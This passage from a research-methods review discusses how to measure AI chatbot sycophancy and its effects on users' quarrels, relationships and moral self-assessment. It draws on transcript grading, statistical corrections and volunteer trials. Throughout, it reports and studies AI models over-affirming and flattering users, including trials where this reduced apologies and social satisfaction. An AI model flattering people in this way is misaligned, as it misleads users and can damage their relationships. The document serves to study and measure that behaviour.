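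The 25% may not have fallen to 12.5%, because a model could improve a great deal on the conversations where its predecessors failed and very little on the rest. Testing on past failures can also exaggerate the improvement, since some of those failures were partly due to chance and might not recur even if the old model tried again. Anthropic says too much changes between models to attribute the improvement to the new training data.

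These percentages are not interchangeable. Claude models alone have scored 79% (the share of clear verdicts on open questions that endorsed the user), 15% on the both-sides test for an older model through the API, 38% on the same test for a newer model in the app, and 25% in real relationship conversations. Cheng and colleagues' endorsement rate counts all affirmation, deserved or not, while Anthropic's grader is meant to count only affirmation that went too far. A claim that sycophancy has risen or fallen makes sense only if both numbers come from the same measure, prompts and route of access.

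### How many transcripts, and how good a grader

Small tilts need large samples. Suppose one model endorses users 50% of the time and another 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about this many graded answers from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,600

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The size of the difference matters most, because the formula squares it. Klem and Peters calculated that 796 answers per condition would be enough to detect a difference between 50% and 57%.

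If the researcher uses the action endorsement rate and discards implicit and neutral answers, as Cheng and colleagues did, getting 1,600 answers that count towards the rate would take about 3,700 questions for a model that gives usable answers as often as GPT-5, and over 11,000 for the model in their study that gave them least often. Several answers to the same question also add less information than as many answers to different questions.

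A larger sample does nothing to correct a grader that makes mistakes. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly sycophantic answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is then:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Take a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which sounds respectable, and let the true rate of sycophancy double.

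| True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.00% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| 10% | 8.00% | 4.50% | 12.50% |

When the true rate of sycophancy doubles from 5% to 10%, the measured rate rises by only 43%. Most answers are acceptable when sycophancy is rare, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces many false alarms. At a true rate of 5%, the grader wrongly flags more answers than it correctly flags. Telling 5% from 10% would take about 430 transcripts per model with a perfect grader, but takes about 1,060 with this one because of its errors.

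A researcher who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is only an assumption, but if Anthropic's grader had the error rates in the example, its 9% overall would correspond to a true rate of about 5%, and its 25% for relationship conversations to about 27%. Relationship conversations would then be five times as likely as the average conversation to be sycophantic, compared with under three times using the measured rates. Anthropic says its grader may misclassify conversations, and that staff checked a small subset by hand where users had given permission.

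Real graders can be much worse than the one in the example. Klem and Peters also used GPT-4o, with the same instructions as in ELEPHANT, to grade whether answers accepted the user's framing without question. In ELEPHANT's own check, the grader had matched the majority of three experts at least 83% of the time on every measure. In Klem and Peters's check, two people agreed about framing on 83 of 100 answers. Of those 83, the people marked 30% as accepting the user's framing, and the grader marked 52%. The published agreement figures imply that the grader had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of only 59%. With such a grader, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two chatbots would appear as only 7 points.

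These error rates are rough because the sample is small, but they show why a grader needs to be validated again for each later model. New models write differently, and the grader may misclassify answers in the new style. If specificity in the earlier example fell from 95% to 90% for a wordier model, the reported rate would rise from 8.75% to 13.5% with no change in the true rate. It is safer to have people label a fresh random sample of answers from every model in the comparison, without knowing which model wrote them, and to correct each model's rate separately.

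### What no transcript contains

Even if the grading were perfect, the woman's transcript would contain only her account of the quarrel. Her sister may have rung because a child was ill, or because she wanted another night out, and the right advice could depend on which. The grader reads the same one-sided story as the chatbot, so it can judge whether the reply was too confident given what the woman typed, but not whether the verdict was right. ELEPHANT uses an invented account of the other side, which is useful for testing a model's consistency but cannot supply facts about a real quarrel.

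Researchers can rely less on the verdict by grading something simpler, such as whether the reply considers why the other person might see things differently. A grader can check whether a reply to the woman mentions her sister's reasons without deciding which of them was right. Cheng and colleagues built a grader for this to analyse the chats in one of their experiments. It agreed with one expert on 85% of a sample and with another on 94%. The chatbot they had instructed to affirm users raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages.

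The chatbot tells the woman that she can get back in touch with her sister when she feels ready, and she closes the app, so the transcript also doesn't show whether she ever calls. *Position* points out that companies rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did, and that they would have to follow up with users to find out. Some users come back and report what happened, but they are a biased sample. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more inclined to return to the chatbot that had affirmed them, so later transcripts would probably overrepresent affirmed users.

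The transcript also doesn't show whom she would have asked if the chatbot had not existed. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned other support, but others may have had it without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges both this gap and the missing outcome, and calls them central to knowing how much AI guidance influences people's decisions. It proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance. Interviews would help establish what people did next, but would be less reliable on what they would have done otherwise, since people can only guess at that.

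Finally, a transcript of one conversation cannot show what happens over many. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu give the example of someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible interpretation, so a reviewer who saw only that reply would approve it. Over the weeks, though, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, until the user finds it hard to consider others.

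They use "trajectory neglect" to mean underestimating harms that depend on a history of use when safety work concentrates on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. The specific error is concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable answer in a sample. Testing longer conversations does not avoid this error if the grader scores only the final reply. The order of replies can also matter, since a later reply may correct an earlier one or build on it.

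Anthropic filtered its conversations for unique users, which is sensible for estimating an average rate but removes most of the information about repeated exposure. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations about relationships in a year and 25% of them are sycophantic. Each user might have about five sycophantic conversations, or a quarter of users might have 20 and the rest none. A sample with one conversation per user would show 25% in both cases. The second case is more worrying if the harm comes from repetition, and it is plausible if some people reliably push back until the chatbot agrees.

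Linking each user's conversations over time would distinguish these cases, but it would not show what caused any change. If a user mentions fewer friends every month, the chatbot may be driving the friends away, or the user may be turning to it because the friends have gone. Li, Jiang and Liu make an argument about which evidence could reveal such harm, and do not claim to have shown that it occurs. They accept that useful advice also changes people, so a change in the user is not necessarily a sign of harm. They also warn that detecting these patterns requires sensitive histories, and that safety research should not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance.

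### Why transcript tests are still necessary

One objection to requiring studies that follow people over time is that they are expensive, and waiting for them could delay systems that do good. Li, Jiang and Liu answer that the evidence should be in proportion to the product, so a tool for one isolated task needs less than a persistent personal adviser. That leaves a large role for transcript tests, which are cheaper and faster. Klem and Peters collected 36,000 answers from consumer chatbots in 19 days, which is less time than a three-week trial would take even without counting recruitment.

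More importantly, every other study design needs transcripts to establish how much affirmation people received. Suppose a trial compares two chatbots and finds no difference in how often people make up with their relatives. If one chatbot endorsed 90% of users and the other 40%, the result is informative about the effect of affirmation. If the real rates were 62% and 58%, because the "neutral" chatbot often approved too, the trial hardly tested that effect. The same applies when a company changes its model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025 that many users found too flattering. Without transcripts from before and after, researchers can't tell how much the advice changed, or how large a change in behaviour to expect.

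Transcript tests can also make some further research unnecessary. If a chatbot's consumer version endorsed users no more often than their own friends would, and objected about as often, there would be little skew and so little reason to look for its social effects. Current models are far from that, at least when their answers are compared with those of strangers.

The most useful transcript study for this purpose would run continuously. Every few weeks, researchers would give the consumer versions of the main chatbots the same set of quarrels, each told from both sides, and include some users who argue back. They would have people label a sample of the answers each time, and keep every answer so that a better grader could later rescore the whole series. Other researchers could then compare this dated record of how affirming each product was with what happened to the people who used it.

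## Choosing measures of relationships, conflict and moral self-assessment

Once researchers know how affirming the advice was, they need to find out what happened to the people who received it. They can ask the recipients, ask their relatives, observe how they interact, or check official records. The table shows what researchers can learn from each source.

| Outcome | The user's report | The other person's report | Observed behaviour | Official records |
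|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Satisfaction, closeness | The same questions, answered separately | Calls, messages, visits, moving out | Divorce; nothing for sisters or friends |
| Conflict | Quarrels and hostile acts | The same acts, as the other person saw them | Insults, silences and apologies in messages | Police reports, court orders, helpline calls |
| Moral self-assessment | How right or good the user feels | How fairly the user behaved | Admitting fault, making amends | None |

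### Relationships

The Couples Satisfaction Index is a standard questionnaire about romantic relationships, with versions of 4, 16 and 32 items. The shortest version includes the item "I have a warm and comfortable relationship with my partner" and a rating of overall happiness. In the English version, the four answers add up to a score between 0 and 21. In *How Happy Are You With Your Relationship?*, Körner and Gauglitz (2026) tested a German translation on 1,526 people. Its reliability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently the items go together, was between 0.89 and 0.91.

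Longer versions are slightly more reliable. NovoPsych's *Couples Satisfaction Index (CSI-16)*, a test vendor's guide, reports a reliability of 0.98 for the 16-item version and correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 with older questionnaires, including the seven-item Relationship Assessment Scale. Correlations that high mean the choice of scale matters little, and the short version leaves time for other questions.

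None of these scales is about sisters. A researcher could replace "partner" with "sister", but would have to check the reliability again. Answers also cluster at the happy end, as they did in every German sample, so a decline would be easier to detect than an improvement.

Researchers can measure contact frequency in any relationship and check it against phone logs. But more contact isn't always better, since two sisters might ring each other every day to argue. Separation is a clearer measure. For couples, researchers can record the date one partner moved out, and for relatives, they could count six months without voluntary contact as separation.

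Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose combining self-reports with behavioural and administrative indicators, although they have not yet tried their framework in a field trial. They argue that someone who sees less of other people may not feel lonely at first but may gradually become worse at getting on with them, and a loneliness questionnaire would miss this.

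### Conflict as a sequence

"Escalation" needs a definition that two people reading the same account would apply in the same way. A workable one treats a conflict as a sequence of stages:

1. Complaint: one person objects to something the other did.
2. Retaliation: the other answers with an insult, a threat or a counter-accusation.
3. Withdrawal: at least one of them stops responding.
4. Break or violence: one ends the relationship or physically attacks the other.

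A conflict escalates if it reaches a later stage than it had reached when the user asked for advice. The babysitting quarrel was already at withdrawal, so escalation would mean, for example, that the woman blocks her sister's number and refuses to attend family events with her. Real quarrels skip stages and go back to earlier ones. Reporting the share of quarrels that reach each stage is better than reporting an average stage, because the stages aren't evenly spaced. Breaks and violence also need separate counts, since leaving a violent partner is a break that may end the violence.

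The best-known questionnaire about conflict is the revised Conflict Tactics Scales, which Murray Straus and colleagues published in 1996. People report how many times in the past year they did various things during disagreements, from explaining their side to physical assault, and how many times their partner did. Körner and Gauglitz used the eight items on psychological aggression, such as "I threatened to hit or throw something at my partner". Reliability was only 0.64, and low reliability makes effects look smaller:

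observed d = true d × √reliability

A true effect of d = 0.20 would appear as 0.16 on this subscale and as 0.19 on a scale with a reliability of 0.90. Counting acts is more concrete than asking people how hostile they are, but a shove in self-defence counts the same as any other.

Questions about milder behaviour are better suited to studying mild affirmation. Körner and Gauglitz also asked couples how often they had argued in the last month (reliability 0.85 for women and 0.89 for men). They also asked how often the couples insulted each other or said nothing for a long time when they disagreed (reliability 0.81 to 0.84). Insults correspond closely to retaliation, and silence to withdrawal.

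A daily diary can show the order of events, which even good monthly questions do not. Each evening both sisters would answer a few questions about whether they had been in touch, who made contact first, whether anyone shouted and whether anyone apologised. Researchers could then see whether the woman's silence came before or after her sister's angry message. However, people tire of diaries, and a nightly question about apologies may prompt people to apologise.

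Messages between the two people provide a record that doesn't depend on either person's memory. Coders who do not know which chatbot the woman used can mark each message as a complaint, an insult, an apology or an attempt to make contact. Cheng and colleagues similarly checked whether participants apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in a dispute. Participants wrote those letters as part of the experiment, whereas a real message thread would show what people sent, though it would miss phone calls and face-to-face conversations.

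These coders need checking, just as the graders of AI advice do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, an experiment on advice about charitable donations, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) dropped five features of the chats because a language model and a human coder agreed on them too rarely.

### Moral self-assessment

The most direct measure is how people judge their own behaviour in the quarrel, which Cheng and colleagues had participants rate from 1 to 7 by how right or wrong it was. The question is easy to answer, but if a chatbot has just told the woman that she was right, she may simply repeat what she read. Asking again a month later would show whether the belief lasted.

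*The Moral Self-Image Scale* (Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel, 2015) offers a broader measure. People rate themselves on nine traits: caring, compassionate, helpful, hard-working, friendly, fair, generous, honest and kind. Each rating runs from 1 (for example, much less caring than the person they want to be) to 9 (much more caring). Reliability was 0.88. Scores changed when people received feedback about their morality and when they recalled their own good or bad deeds.

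A scale that moves this easily can help detect an effect, but a rise can have more than one cause. The woman's score might go up because the chatbot praised her for standing firm, or because she rang her sister and felt good about it. Jordan and colleagues also describe a theory that people who feel good about their morality allow themselves to relax, while those who feel bad about it try to make amends. If so, affirmation could reduce apologies by raising moral self-image, but a researcher would have to measure both apologies and moral self-image to test this.

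People can also rate themselves against others. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants compare themselves with the average person and, separately, with specific people in their lives. The second comparison is more relevant to a quarrel, because a woman may think she is quite ordinary and still think she is better than her sister.

Intellectual humility is the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. Questionnaires typically ask people how much they agree that their opinions could turn out to be mistaken. Because humility is a general disposition, a few weeks of advice about quarrels may barely affect it. Even if a trial finds no change in humility, a participant may still have become less able to see why her sister was upset.

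### Intentions and actions

Experiments often measure repair intention because they can do so within minutes. Cheng and colleagues measured it by combining ratings of willingness to apologise, to improve the situation and to change one's own behaviour. But people don't always do what they intend. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that, after getting AI feedback on a review they had written, 40 of 51 participants intended to revise it and 29 did. The gap may be larger for repair intention, since apologising to a sister is probably harder than editing a document.

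In a trial, it matters most whether a *difference* in intentions becomes a difference in actions. Suppose 60 of 100 women with a neutral chatbot intend to ring their sisters, compared with 50 of 100 with an affirming one. If 80% of those who intend to ring do so in each group, 48 and 40 women ring, and the difference only shrinks from ten to eight. But the ten extra women in the neutral group may have been wavering, and most of them may never ring. Then about 40 sisters might get a call in each group, despite the difference in intentions.

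The donation experiment shows that opinions of advice can differ greatly without a clear difference in behaviour. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. They rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), and it affirmed them far more often. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, but the differences were not statistically significant.

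This is only weak evidence that affirmation leaves behaviour unchanged. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot and the humans suggested almost the same one, about £36, so people had little difference in advice to act on. The results are also compatible with AI advice reducing donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. But measuring only what people thought of their adviser would have given a very misleading picture of their donations.

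A follow-up survey can ask what people have done since the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Such reports are closer to behaviour than intentions are, but they still rely on the user's word. Researchers who look for actions in chat transcripts can use the coding instructions from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which count only actions that the user says have happened and so exclude "I'm going to ring her". Coders also can't assume that the AI caused an action just because the user discussed it in the chat.

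### When the yardstick changes

Recalibration is a change in the internal standard by which people rate themselves. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) explains it with an example like this one. Someone with chronic back pain rates it 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After having a kidney stone, which is far more painful than anything she had imagined, she rates the same back pain 3.

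The same thing can happen with judgements of character. Vanier and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, although interviews suggested that it had helped. The researchers attributed this to a change in participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic. Affirmation could instead make people judge themselves more leniently. The woman might rate herself 5 out of 9 for caring before the advice and 6 afterwards without having treated anyone differently.

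Changes of this kind can be as large as the effects researchers hope to detect. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies and found that median recalibration effects were mostly between d = 0.20 and 0.30. The effect on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial was 0.20. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of qualitative research, describes a study of cancer patients in which the reference group people used to judge themselves changed between surveys in 44% of comparisons. Serious illness is a much bigger event than advice from a chatbot, so these figures don't predict how much chatbot advice would change people's standards. Recalibration cancels out in a trial if it is the same in both groups, but it would bias the comparison if affirmation itself changed the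 standards of one group.

Relationship ratings have the same problem. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, affirmed participants became less satisfied with their social interactions but spent no less time with other people. The researchers suggest that an AI that understands people effortlessly leads them to expect more from everyone else. So the woman might rate her sister lower even though her sister is as kind as before. That would be a loss for both sisters, but it is different from treating each other worse.

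One remedy is the then-test. At the end of the study, the woman rates again how caring she was at the start. If she first gave herself a 5 and now gives herself a 6 for that same time, her standard for being caring has probably changed. But the test depends on memory, and Vanier and colleagues warn that people may work out their past state from how they feel now and whether they expect to have changed. The test is especially doubtful here because the chatbot has been telling the woman how to see her past behaviour.

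A safer measure is to have participants rate a fictional case before and after the study, such as a man who hangs up on his brother and ignores him for four days. His behaviour is the same both times, so if affirmed participants become more lenient towards him than the others do, their standards have shifted. That shift is also a finding, because someone who now thinks four days of silence is fine has changed her mind about how people should treat their relatives.

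### The other person's account

When the woman describes the quarrel to a researcher, she may leave out what she left out of her prompt. Her sister's account is one-sided too, but the chatbot hasn't told her sister that the woman was right. If they agree that the woman rang on Sunday and that the call went badly, researchers can be fairly confident that both are true. A disagreement about who was rude is worth recording, because a growing gap between their accounts may be an effect of the advice.

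Körner and Gauglitz had partners fill in questionnaires separately and matched them with codes. In their larger sample of couples, they kept 510 people and excluded 128 whose partner's data were missing. Missing answers are a serious problem in research on conflict, because a sister who no longer speaks to the user is probably the least likely to take part, and the worst quarrels would then be missing from the data. Recruiting pairs before they quarrel reduces this problem, but some people will still drop out. If the user is afraid of the other person, researchers should not contact that person at all.

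### Official records

Records avoid flattering self-reports and can cover a whole country, but they miss most of what mild affirmation might change, such as sisters who stop speaking to each other. Divorce records cover only married couples, and a divorce can come years after the advice that contributed to it. Divorce rates also depend on the law. England and Wales introduced no-fault divorce in April 2022, with a process that takes at least about 26 weeks, so a change in the figures around that time may reflect the new procedure more than any change in marriages.

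Police and court records contain only the incidents that someone reported, and affirmation could change how often people report. If a chatbot tells a frightened woman that her partner's behaviour is unacceptable, she may call the police for the first time. Recorded violence would rise even if actual violence fell. Helpline figures have a similar flaw, since chatbots may increase the number of calls by referring users to helplines.

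Records are most useful as a late check on serious outcomes in very large populations. A survey that asks about both reported and unreported violence would help to distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in reporting.

### Combining the measures

No single measure avoids all these problems, but four together cover most of them.

Researchers should name one primary outcome before they collect data. A study that tested a dozen unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level would have a 46% chance of finding at least one "effect" by luck. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four primary outcomes, which is a reason to replicate that result. For quarrels, a good primary outcome is whether the user makes a first move (a call, visit or message to try to end the quarrel) within 30 days. Users can record this in a diary, which is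 available for more people than any other source. A change in users' standards for judging their relationships would distort this measure little, because they report whether they did something rather than rate how things are going.

The second measure is the other person's report of whether that attempt took place and seemed sincere. The third is behavioural, such as coding the messages of people who agree to share them.

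The fourth is a control outcome, such as satisfaction with one's commute. It should share the weaknesses of the main measures, but affirming advice about relationships should not affect it. If affirmed participants also rate their commutes more highly, the chatbot may have made them more cheerful or more generous with ratings in general. In studies without random assignment, a control outcome can also reveal pre-existing differences between groups. For example, if users of a more affirming chatbot had more quarrels before they started using it, its advice cannot have caused those earlier quarrels.

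### What to ask the two sisters

Suppose the sisters joined a study of family pairs a few months before the babysitting quarrel. The study randomly assigns users either an ordinary chatbot or the same chatbot without the tilt towards affirmation. When the woman opens her chatbot to ask about the quarrel, she first sees a short survey.

| When | The woman | Her sister |
|---|---|---|
| On joining | Closeness, moral self-image, any fear of her sister | Closeness, any fear of the woman |
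| Before the advice | What happened, how right she was (1–7), the fictional brothers, her journey to work | What happened, how fairly the woman behaved (1–7) |
| Each evening for 30 days | Any contact, who started it, any shouting, ignored messages or apologies | The same questions |
| After 30 days | The first two surveys again | The first two surveys again, and whether any attempt to make up seemed sincere |
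| After six months | Whether they are in touch, and how satisfied she is with the relationship | The same questions |

Independent readers who do not know which chatbot the woman used would read both first accounts and judge whether she owed an apology. The researchers would then compare averages between the two groups of pairs.

| Affirmed users, compared with the others | Their sisters' reports | First moves and messages | Likely interpretation |
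|---|---|---|---|
| Surer that they were right | More hurt, less close | Fewer first moves and apologies | Harm, if an apology was due |
| Calmer, and clearer about what they will agree to | Fairer conversations | As many first moves, fewer insults | Benefit |
| Higher ratings of themselves | No difference | No difference | Only a change in self-description |
| Less afraid of a relative who threatens them | Not collected, for safety | Fewer first moves | Benefit, despite less repair |

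The third pattern is the easiest to get wrong. A study should report "no difference" only if it was precise enough to rule out a difference worth caring about, and even then a difference may appear later. A woman who thinks slightly better of herself after 30 days might treat her sister just as before, but be slower to apologise the next time they quarrel. The six-month survey should therefore also include questions for both sisters about any new quarrels and how they ended.

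## Trials with recruited volunteers and what they found

Researchers can test the effects of affirming advice without a chatbot company's permission. They recruit paid volunteers online, connect a chat page to an existing model, give the model different instructions for different groups, and send everyone the same questionnaire. In these trials, people used a chatbot for periods ranging from a few minutes to four weeks. The shortest trials show clearly that affirmation, compared with criticism, changes what people say about a quarrel. The longer trials had smaller effects on fewer outcomes, and in several of them the researchers varied something other than affirmation.

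### One session

Cheng and colleagues ran three one-session experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants read one of four disputes adapted from Reddit, imagined being the person who had posted it, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

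The table shows how much the affirmed group differed from the criticised group on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | How right they felt | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|
| 2a: written dispute, 804 people | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| 2b: written dispute, 801 people | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| 3: live chat about a real conflict, 800 people | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

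The effects were smaller when the conflict was real. People probably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, and the critical replies were better justified in the written disputes, because a crowd had already judged the poster to be in the wrong. The intervals for the live chat imply standardised effects of roughly d = 0.6 for feeling right and 0.25 for repair intention, which are still large for a single conversation.

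The written experiments also tested whether a reply's tone or stated author might weaken the effect. Experiment 2a made some replies sound warm and human and others machine-like, and experiment 2b told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Neither change detectably affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them about as much when they thought an AI had. If that holds outside the laboratory, a friend who tells the woman she was right to hang up on her sister may affect her much as a chatbot would. The difference between chatbots and friends would then depend mainly on how often each tells people they were right.

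Cheng and colleagues also read letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. The writer apologised or admitted fault in 50% of letters in the affirmed group and 75% in the criticised group. These letters are the closest the research comes to observing an apology, but they appear to have been written to imaginary people, because Cheng and colleagues describe asking for a letter only in the written-dispute experiments. In the live chat, participants wrote about their impressions of the AI instead.

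The live chat also has limits. Of 1,713 people recruited, 881 did not qualify, mostly because they had never experienced anything "very similar" to one of four example conflicts. These concerned relationship boundaries, interfering in someone else's business, leaving someone out, and making someone uncomfortable. The researchers chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes situations so that opinions could change and nobody would be distressed. People in a bitter inheritance dispute might respond differently. Some of the recalled conflicts had presumably ended long before, so the question about apologising would be partly hypothetical.

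Participants answered questions within minutes of the chat, and the researchers then told them that they had been randomly assigned an AI that agreed or disagreed with them. Telling them was ethical, given that people had been told their behaviour was morally unacceptable, but it also undid the treatment, so nobody could check a month later whether the affirmed participants had apologised less.

The biggest gap is the lack of a neutral group, without which the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism. The reported 10% fall in repair intention implies averages of about 4.9 in the criticised group and 4.4 in the affirmed group. If people who talked to a neutral chatbot would have averaged 4.85, affirmation caused nearly all of the difference. If they would have averaged 4.45, nearly all of it came from criticism, and affirmation on its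 own has almost no effect.

Even if affirmation caused the whole difference in repair intention, a mild skew would have a smaller effect. The 20-point tilt in the invented example of a hundred women is a fifth of the contrast between these two chatbots. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, that tilt would lower average repair intention by about 0.1 points, or d = 0.05.

Other one-session experiments looked beyond personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), a single conversation with sycophantic AI led people to hold more extreme political views, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. This makes it more plausible that affirmation hardens opinions in general, but holding firmer political views doesn't mean people will contact their family less.

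*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) is useful because one of its groups used a GPT model with its default behaviour instead of one told to flatter. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Average confidence among the 105 people in that group rose by 5.4 points over three rounds (d = 0.24, interval 0.04 to 0.43). That figure compares the same people before and after, so some of the rise could come from spending longer on the puzzle.

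### Three weeks of affirming advice

The longest trial to vary affirmation itself is Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of 1,364 people, the fourth of their five main studies. Participants given an affirming, neutral or challenging AI had 12 conversations with it, each at least seven turns long. They chose topics from 16 prompts about doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers used these topics because uncritical support for such choices could do harm, so the trial was more likely to find an effect than one about everyday questions.

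The table compares the affirming group with the neutral group. The researchers had named the first four outcomes as primary before they began.

| Outcome | Standardised difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
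| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions (exploratory) | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |

Only one of the four primary outcomes changed, and it measures where people turn for advice, not how they treat others. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so a large change in intellectual humility after three weeks is very unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a change of 0.1.

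The lower satisfaction with social interactions is the finding closest to the social harm people worry about, and it remained significant after a correction for comparing several groups. Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that an effortlessly understanding AI raises what people expect of each other, and this has some statistical support. On average, participants in the neutral group felt more understood by people than by their AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the affirming group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

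But the trial did not test this explanation directly, because the researchers randomised the chatbot, not the gap. Someone who fell out with a friend during those three weeks for reasons unrelated to the chatbot would probably have felt less understood by people and less satisfied with them, which would produce the same statistical pattern.

A one-session study of 592 people gives the explanation some independent support. Participants discussed a personal situation with either an affirming or a neutral AI. Those who used the affirming AI expected to need more effort to make a chosen confidant understand the situation (d = 0.18). The difference was slightly larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. These were predictions, and the study did not check whether participants later had the conversation or how it went.

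Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether the effects were larger for some people than for others. In the three-week trial, participants with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice did not respond differently on the primary outcomes. This is only weak evidence that the shift is similar across people, because a trial that can barely detect an average effect of 0.2 will usually miss differences between subgroups.

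### Less repair, but no more blame

Another possible explanation for the fall in social satisfaction was that people who discuss their conflicts with an affirming AI come away thinking worse of the other person. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict scenario, participants who had used an affirming AI did not blame the other person more than those who had used a neutral AI, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

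Most of the apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues' findings can be explained. Their comparison was with criticism, which may itself make people more willing to apologise. The two teams also asked about different things. The woman can decide she was right to refuse a third weekend of babysitting, and see no need to apologise, without blaming her sister for asking.

The studies are also imprecise enough that both could be right. If the 1,099 participants were in two equal groups, the margin of error would be about d = 0.12. If half of the fall in repair intention in the live chat came from affirmation and half from criticism, the part due to affirmation would be about d = 0.13. A study with 1,099 participants would miss an effect of that size on blame almost as often as it detected one.

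The two studies are harder to reconcile on perspective-taking. Cheng and colleagues noticed that their affirming chatbot seldom raised the other person's point of view, and they suggested that this narrowed users' attention to themselves and made them less willing to make amends. If this is right, Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral AI, which was designed to set out several perspectives, should have left people better at seeing the other side than the affirming AI did. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such difference. In the three-week trial, though, the affirming AI's advice was less prosocial and more self-focused than that of the other AIs.

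People who read several perspectives may keep the one that suits them, or one conversation may be too short to change how someone thinks about another person. Affirmed participants in the live chat may also have been less willing to apologise mainly because nobody had told them they were wrong. If so, criticism would account for most of the difference, and the social harm of an affirming chatbot would depend on whether it replaces advisers who criticise.

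An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people with a current quarrel to an affirming, neutral or critical chatbot, or to no chat. It would then ask them all how right they think they were, how much they blame the other person, how that person sees the quarrel, and whether they intend to apologise. If affirmation discourages repair, people who used the affirming chatbot should be less willing to apologise than those who used the neutral one. If criticism explains the earlier result, the affirming and neutral groups should be similar, and only the criticised group should differ. Comparison with the no-chat group would show whether talking to any chatbot makes a difference.

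### Whether people act on the advice

Affirming advice can change relationships only if people act on it or it changes how they think. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

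But 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the advice. That suggests many people will report following advice after almost any pleasant conversation, either because the advice was easy to follow or because they thought the researchers hoped for a yes. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is a more cautious measure of the extra influence of personal advice. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

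The trial did not vary how affirming the chatbot was. An automated grader scored how sycophantic each conversation was, and the overall score had no clear relationship with whether people followed the advice. When the researchers split the score into parts, they found that people followed the advice more often after conversations with more flattery and validation-seeking. They had not planned this analysis, and it cannot show causation. People eager for encouragement may draw more praise from a chatbot and also be more willing to follow its advice.

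Ibrahim and colleagues' trial offers better evidence on this point because they randomly assigned who received affirmation. Participants who received it reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice. The quality of the reasoning may also matter. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Crude flattery may therefore have less influence than mild affirmation, which usually comes with a sensible reason, such as the need to set boundaries.

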